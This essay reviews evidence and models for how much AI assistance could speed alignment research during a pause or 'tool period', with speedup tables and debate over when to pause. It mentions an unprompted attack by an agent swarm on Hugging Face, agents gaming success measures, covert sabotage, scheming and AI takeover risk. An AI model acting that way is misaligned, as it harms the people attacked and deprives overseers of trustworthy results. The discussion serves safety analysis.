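In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used "shadow evaluations" to assess research whose quality nobody can measure automatically. They gave agents the central question of a finished paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to review the result. The agents could not look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

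They did this for two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, a topic close to alignment. The other was about detecting when a model's input no longer resembles its training data. For each question, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for GPUs.

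The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help only for logistics, such as a bug in the software that ran them. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

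Both reviewers thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas. But the agents then tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and never made a major change to their approach. On the personas question, they planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats or narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. They left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

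A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, had similar problems, although that agent ran out of money instead of leaving money unspent. The reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and experiments, which more time would probably not have fixed.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written what they were grading, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. They have published the reviews, as well as the logs and drafts for cases where the original paper is already public, so others can check whether the work was as poor as the reviewers thought.

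While AI is used as a tool by human researchers, the agents' failures may matter less than their engineering. The agents went wrong at points where a researcher directing an assistant would normally step in, for example by noticing that a dataset was too small to justify dropping an idea. The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, though they buried the serious ones among minor ones. These results are compatible with a large speedup for a person who makes the main decisions and leaves the engineering to AI, but they don't measure that speedup because no person worked alongside the agents.

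### Is judgment the bottleneck?

*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, March 2026) argued that AI would soon take over most technical execution. The remaining bottlenecks would be judging which research directions are worth pursuing and formalization, which means turning a vague worry into a precise question. For example, researchers who worry that a model will pretend to be aligned need to define this carefully before they can write a test and trust that it measures the right thing.

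Africa expected AI to automate nearly all well-specified engineering within 6 to 12 months. For formalization, he expected a gain of about 2x, mainly from using AI to suggest many possible definitions, and no dramatic change for 18 months. Someone would still have to recognise which definition captured the original worry. If he is right, experienced researchers with good judgment become more valuable as research becomes easier to carry out. He recommends that funders support them instead of paying for more people to run experiments.

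David Africa's evidence comes largely from conversations with research teams, and he calls the quantitative evidence on formalization "thin". He is apparently the same David Africa who reviewed the personas paper for Kirgis and colleagues. If so, one of the paper's two reviewers was well qualified to judge it but had already argued publicly for its conclusion.

The opposing view is that research is mostly routine iteration. Anthropic argues that major new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This argument is about AI progress in general, where feedback is usually clearer than in alignment. But the interpretability researcher made a similar point about safety. The researcher still thought good ideas were the main bottleneck, but said that testing them took up a huge amount of human attention on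 tasks that moderately capable agents could do.

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay by an alignment researcher, takes a position between these views. It predicts that alignment will take many rounds of experiments, not just "one clever idea," and that AI will help but won't solve the problem by itself.

Wen and colleagues question whether agents need taste, since trying many directions may work just as well when a score can be used to pick the best result. But they conclude that the bottleneck for alignment will move to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without gaming them. Designing such evaluations is a form of the formalization that Africa describes. So the two sides agree more than they seem to about what people would still have to do, and disagree mainly about how much of today's work that makes up.

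How much AI speeds up alignment research depends largely on the share of researchers' time that goes to tasks AI can accelerate. Suppose an alignment researcher spends 60% of their time on formalization and judgment, which AI does not speed up, and AI makes the other 40% ten times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the overall speedup is 1/(0.6 + 0.4/10), or 1.56x. Even if the other 40% took no time, the speedup would be only 1/0.6, or 1.67x.

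The table varies the share of time spent on judgment and allows for a little AI help with that judgment. In every case, the rest of the work is ten times as fast.

| Share of time on formalization and judgment | AI gives no help with it | 1.2x on it | 2x on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7x | 3.1x | 4.5x |
| 60% | 1.56x | 1.9x | 2.9x |
| 80% | 1.2x | 1.5x | 2.4x |

Once AI has made routine work ten times as fast, speeding up judgment helps far more than speeding up routine work further. In the 60% case, a 1.2x speedup on judgment raises the total speedup more than making all the other work instant would. If Africa's guess of 2x applied to all of that 60%, the total would be 2.9x. Even his view therefore allows for a substantial speedup, though one below 2.9x, because he expects AI to help only at the margins with choosing research directions.

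The interpretability estimates roughly indicate which row is realistic. If tools make routine work ten times as fast and don't speed up the rest, a total speedup of 3–5x means the rest is only about 11% to 26% of the work. The revised estimate of 1.5–2x implies 44% to 63%. Researchers might do better than this by changing how they work, since they can sometimes run quick experiments instead of thinking carefully about which one to run. That is harder when each experiment takes hours and its result is difficult to interpret, as the team found on real models.

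## How much alignment work a tool period could buy

A baseline year is the amount of research a field would do in one year without AI assistance. If AI doubles the pace of alignment research for a year, the field does two baseline years of work. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many baseline years of alignment work a tool period would produce, so the calculations here are original and use rough figures from studies of other kinds of work.

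How much alignment work a tool period allows depends heavily on how the period ends. Governments or companies might agree on an end date, or the period might last until AI becomes capable enough that developers consider it dangerous. In the second case, faster AI progress would shorten the period.

### If the period ends on a set date

Suppose the period lasts *W* calendar years and alignment research runs at *s_a* times its unaided pace. The work done, in baseline years, is

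*A* = *s_a* × *W*.

The table applies this to a two-year period. The last column assumes that computing power is fixed and limits alignment research as much as it limits other AI research in Greenblatt's formula, which uses an exponent of 0.55.

| Researcher uplift | Baseline years if computing power is no limit | Baseline years if it is |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.4x (lowest median for value in METR's survey) | 2.8 | 2.4 |
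| 2x (highest median for value) | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| 2.83x (Kwa's simplest model) | 5.7 | 3.5 |

The middle column is probably closer to the truth for theory, and the last column for experiments on large models.

Two years without any AI would produce two baseline years, so the time alone accounts for much of the total. In the last column, AI adds only 0.4 to 1.5 baseline years. AI contributes more than the time only if it more than doubles the pace of alignment research.

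A tool period might also ease the limit on computing power. If developers postponed a large training run, they could lend the chips to alignment researchers. Doubling those researchers' computing power, along with a 2x uplift, would raise the total from 2.9 baseline years to 4.0.

For a period of a given length, the total work done depends only on the average speedup. If the speedup rose steadily from 1.5x to 2.5x, two years would again give 4.0 baseline years. It would probably grow less than that if developers released no new models during the period, though researchers could still improve the software around existing models.

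The length of the tool period needed is the amount of baseline work divided by the speedup. If making advanced AI safe takes ten baseline years of research, the field needs five calendar years at 2x and just over seven at 1.4x. To finish in two years, alignment research would have to run at 5x, which would require a researcher uplift of almost 19x if computing power stayed fixed. Nobody knows how many baseline years the work would take, and disagreement about that number affects the answer at least as much as disagreement about the speedup.

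### If the period ends at a level of capability

Now suppose the period ends when AI reaches a certain capability. Let *K* be the number of years this would take at the unaided pace of AI progress, and *s_c* the factor by which AI speeds that progress up. Then

*W* = *K* / *s_c* and *A* = *K* × *s_a* / *s_c*.

If the capability would take three years to reach without AI assistance, and AI makes overall progress 1.5x as fast, it arrives in two years. Alignment researchers then have one year less to do their work.

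| Alignment speedup | Baseline years of alignment work | Change from no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25x | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 1.5x | 3.0 | 0 |
| 2x | 4.0 | +1.0 |

Equal speedups buy nothing. In the first row, every alignment researcher works faster than before, and the field still gets less done in time.

The gap could become much larger if AI sped up one kind of research before the other. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* describes a scenario where capabilities research reaches a 10x speedup in 2030 and alignment research only in 2032. If alignment research stayed near its old pace in between, it would make about two years of progress while capabilities research made what would previously have taken 20 years. In the essay's more hopeful scenario, alignment research speeds up first because capabilities research has to wait for computing power.

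In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked how likely AI progress is to accelerate threefold. The participants were 8 people with experience in AI research or forecasting and 10 superforecasters, who had excellent records in forecasting competitions. METR measured progress by effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms. If developers use twice the computing power and better algorithms halve the amount they need, effective compute grows fourfold.

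METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. If AI turned out to be better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians would be 20.5% and 18%, so most of the disagreement would disappear.

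If *K* is three years, a threefold acceleration would shorten the period to one year. Alignment research would have to run at 3x during that year to get as much done as it would have in three years without AI. At 2x, it would get two years' worth of work done, one year less.

The pilot is weak evidence about how likely this is. It had only 18 participants, some of whom seemed to interpret the question differently, and METR calls the results suggestive. Its measure also includes growth in computing power, so a threefold acceleration could come partly from that growth rather than from AI assistance, though participants thought computing power was unlikely to accelerate rapidly. METR published the pilot soon after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, before most of the gains that AI companies reported in 2026.

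Forethought, a research organisation cited in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, gives a higher estimate, with a probability of about 60% that more than three years of progress would fit into less than one. Forethought assumes that AI has already completely automated AI research, which METR did not assume in its main question.

### The cost of holding back agents

Alignment researchers would lose part of the speedup in a tool period, because much of the gain that people reported in 2026 came from agents.

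If holding back agents cut the alignment speedup from 2x to 1.3x, the period would have to be more than 1.54 times as long (2/1.3) to produce more alignment work than it would have with agents. If it would have lasted two years with agents, it would have to last more than about three years and one month without them.

Some of that time would come from slower capabilities research, because developers would lose their agents too. In the earlier case, overall progress runs at 1.5x and alignment at 2x, which produces 4.0 baseline years of alignment work. If AI used only as a tool still sped up capabilities research by 1.2x, the dangerous capability would arrive in two and a half years. Alignment researchers, working at 1.3x, would do 3.25 baseline years of work in that time. Even if capabilities research fell back to its unaided pace, they would do only 3.9.

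On these numbers, holding back agents would reduce the amount of alignment work unless developers also slowed down in another way, such as by limiting the computing power they use for training. The calculation leaves out the main reason to hold agents back, which is that they may be dangerous or produce research people can't trust. A smaller amount of reliable work might well be more valuable than a larger amount done with such agents.

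Both speedups in the comparison are guesses. The table shows how much longer the period would have to be for other values.

| Alignment speedup without agents | If agents would give 2x | If agents would give 3x |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 1.8 times as long | 2.7 times |
| 1.3x | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 1.5x | 1.3 times | 2.0 times |
| 1.8x | 1.1 times | 1.7 times |

No study has cleanly measured how much 2026 models help people who use them without agents. The trials from 2022 to 2024 used much weaker models, and the later studies mostly let people use agents. Researchers could fill this gap with a trial in which all participants use the same recent model, but half direct each step and half hand over whole tasks.

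Developers could avoid the loss by allowing agents for alignment research only. With alignment at 2x and capabilities at 1.2x, the earlier case would yield 5.0 baseline years. But an agent that can do alignment research can probably do capabilities research too, so outsiders would struggle to check such a rule. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, sees this as a general difficulty with restraint, which is meant to give alignment research more time and so has to let that research continue. An exemption would also have alignment researchers relying on an untrusted agent for safety work, which worries Bengio and colleagues.

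### When to pause

A pause of a given length produces more alignment work if it starts when AI is more helpful. Two years at a 1.2x speedup produce as much as 2.4 years of work at the baseline pace, and two years at 2x produce as much as 4.0. But waiting for better tools also brings developers closer to dangerous AI. People who disagree about when to pause often disagree about whether a large speedup or serious danger will come first.

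Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to radically improve safety but can't yet disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. He argues that if the world can hold back AI development for only a limited time, it should spend that time in the sweet spot. Researchers would get less help from AI during an earlier pause, and during a later one they would be working with systems that could overpower everyone.

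Beyond alignment research, he thinks AI could strengthen computer security, improve forecasts of risk and help rivals reach agreements that each can verify. Better security would make it harder for AI to take over at any given level of capability, so it could lengthen the sweet spot as well as make better use of it.

Carlsmith isn't sure the sweet spot will exist, and doubts it would last long. He also questions the idea of a fixed budget for restraint, because a first pause could give governments and companies practice that makes the next one easier. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, his next essay on the subject, he concludes that there is "a real shot" at automating this work safely, but many ways to fail.

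Others expect AI to contribute little until people have made radical progress on alignment on their own. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. According to Carlsmith, its leaders think ordinary human researchers won't be enough either, and would want a long global pause while scientists find ways to enhance human abilities. On this view, the speedup on the work that matters most is close to 1x, and there is little reason to wait for better tools.

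Kwa has argued that AI will speed up safety research substantially before it becomes dangerous. He thought models were getting better at research skills such as programming and mathematics faster than they were becoming misaligned or learning to sabotage work covertly. In his view, AI could become seriously dangerous before it could double the pace of research only if both misalignment and the ability to sabotage jumped suddenly. He admitted that tests of alignment and of research judgment were poor, and said he would change his mind if models' research judgment stopped improving while their misbehaviour became more frequent or serious.

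One critic thought AI would more likely pose significant risks before it sped up research much, which would mean pausing early. The critic objected that the harmlessness of existing models is little evidence that a future model able to double the pace of research on aligning superhuman AI would also be harmless. Another critic suggested that AI might become creative and misaligned at the same time.

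Kwa now estimates the uplift for Anthropic's researchers at around 2.5x, and AI has not caused a catastrophe. This supports him if general researcher uplift is the right measure, but the critic was talking about the hardest alignment research, where nobody has measured a speedup.

Misbehaviour has also become more serious. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The damage was small, but Anthropic's chief executive worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned swarm could take control of computers across the whole internet. If he is right, large speedups and serious danger could arrive close together, which would make it very hard to time a pause well.

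Katja Grace's *AI pause the case for ASAP* criticises the plan of waiting for the most helpful AI before pausing. Grace doubts anyone could stop development at exactly the right moment, and expects AI to become more dangerous while governments and companies try to slow it. If stopping took six months and progress ran at 1.5 times the old pace, AI would advance as much as it previously did in nine months. She thinks a pause now would make later ones more likely, because it would build the necessary machinery and show people that a pause is possible.

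Readers of her essay disagreed about both points. One thought the US government could get most of the way to a domestic pause very quickly by telling the big companies to stop. Another expected an international agreement to take years to negotiate and two more years to take effect. A third saw about a 50% chance that an early pause would make a later one more likely, since a pause with no obvious benefit could discredit the idea. Some drew opposite lessons from COVID-19, which gave governments practice in responding to a pandemic but left many people opposed to the measures.

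The essay *Stop AI now* raises the worry that the heads of AI companies may be unable to stop at the critical moment even if they see the danger. A company that stopped would take a definite loss to avoid a possible disaster, perhaps while its rivals kept going.

### Amodei's proposal for an extra year or two

In September 2026, Amodei called on developers to slow down. He argued that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would use the time for more careful operations, alignment, interpretability and testing.

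If alignment research runs at 1.4 to 2 times its baseline speed, an extra year or two would yield 1.4 to 4.0 baseline years of work, or 1.2 to 2.9 if computing power limits the research. That work comes on top of what researchers would have done before the critical models arrived.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models could neither act coherently as agents nor deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a separate reason to prefer a later slowdown, because it concerns the models researchers study as well as the tools they use. If he is right, a baseline year of experiments on today's models is worth more than one on the models of 2023, and the formulas don't include this difference. The argument is weaker for theory, which depends less on capable models.

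In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he still rejects stopping or pausing AI development, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. Instead, he suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers may use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day waiting period.

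Unlike holding back agents for everyone, a waiting period of this kind covers only capabilities work, so alignment researchers could use the new model at once and keep their full speedup. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* similarly suggested that companies apply each new model to safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives AI Futures Project's estimates of how much time such rules would gain. The table shows the median delay to two milestones and the alignment work that each delay would allow at a 2x speedup.

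| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Extra alignment work at 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 4 to 8 baseline weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 4 to 10 baseline months |

The longer rule would therefore add much less than a year, even though Lifland generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. He stresses that the medians come from very wide distributions. A pause in one activity can also gain much less time overall than it lasts. AI Futures Project modelled a six-week delay to one pre-training run while other research continued, and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

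Lifland doesn't think an extra year or two would be enough. He believes reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, even if AI companies use AI to speed up safety research. His group wants developers to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead.

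That lead limits what one country can do alone. Carlsmith describes a developer that slows down while it is ahead and uses the time for safety work as "burning a lead". At a 2x speedup, a six-month lead would allow a year's worth of alignment work at the baseline pace, after which the developer would have to speed up or fall behind. Lifland says the US lead over China is far shorter than the many years he thinks are necessary, and concludes that an agreement is probably required.

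Carlsmith, who works for Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks such an agreement may be easier than people assume. If racing carries a high enough risk of human extinction, each side may prefer to go slowly as long as the other does too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. He also warns that restraint can do harm, for instance by concentrating power in whoever enforces it or giving an advantage to authoritarian governments. Any alignment work gained has to be weighed against those harms.

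### What the formulas leave out

Some steps in alignment research can't go faster, however good the tools are. If half the time in a study is spent waiting for evidence of how a model behaves in use, Amdahl's law implies that AI can at most double the study's pace.

Waiting matters even more for institutions. Chan and colleagues point out that societies already take years to understand and respond to a new technology, and that faster AI research may not speed this up. A two-year tool period would give lawmakers and the public roughly two years to deliberate, however much AI sped up research, so a long period with modest tools could serve them better than a short one with excellent tools.

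People also need time to learn new tools. If alignment teams took a year to climb steadily from 1x to 2x, they would do 3.5 baseline years of work in two years, instead of the 4.0 they would do at 2x throughout. At the company that He and colleagues studied, most of the gain built up after developers first adopted AI. Researchers could shorten this delay by preparing before the period starts. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* recommends writing detailed project proposals that AI could help carry out, and building research software that people can plug each new model into. It also suggests publishing notes and failed experiments, which would give AI more safety research to learn from.

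The formulas also hold the number of researchers fixed. If companies moved capabilities researchers to alignment during a tool period, the field could do considerably more, though the newcomers would need training and could not all work on the same problem at once.

The most serious omission may be wrong results that pass review. Chan and colleagues say there is little data on how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI. Researchers who do less of the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. But AI could also help with checking, so it isn't clear whether the problem will grow.

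If a fifth of the results from a tool period were wrong, 4.0 baseline years of work would contain 3.2 years of sound research. The loss could be greater because a conclusion can depend on several results. If one result in ten is wrong and a conclusion needs four independent results, all four will be right about 66% of the time.

Testing AI for hidden goals would not remove this risk. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) discusses a plan to build agents for experimental alignment work after confirming that they aren't scheming. The paper defines scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective, so an agent that isn't scheming may still sometimes game the measure of success. Its experiments could then look successful without solving the problem, as some did when Wen and colleagues gave agents a score to raise.

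Such errors may do more harm in alignment research than elsewhere. A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that developers can recover from a failed attempt to improve capabilities, but might not recover from a failure of alignment. A tool period makes some mistakes easier to survive, because people can keep checking results before they build riskier systems. But if a wrong result convinces developers that those systems are safe, they may end the period early and lose the time they needed to find the mistake.
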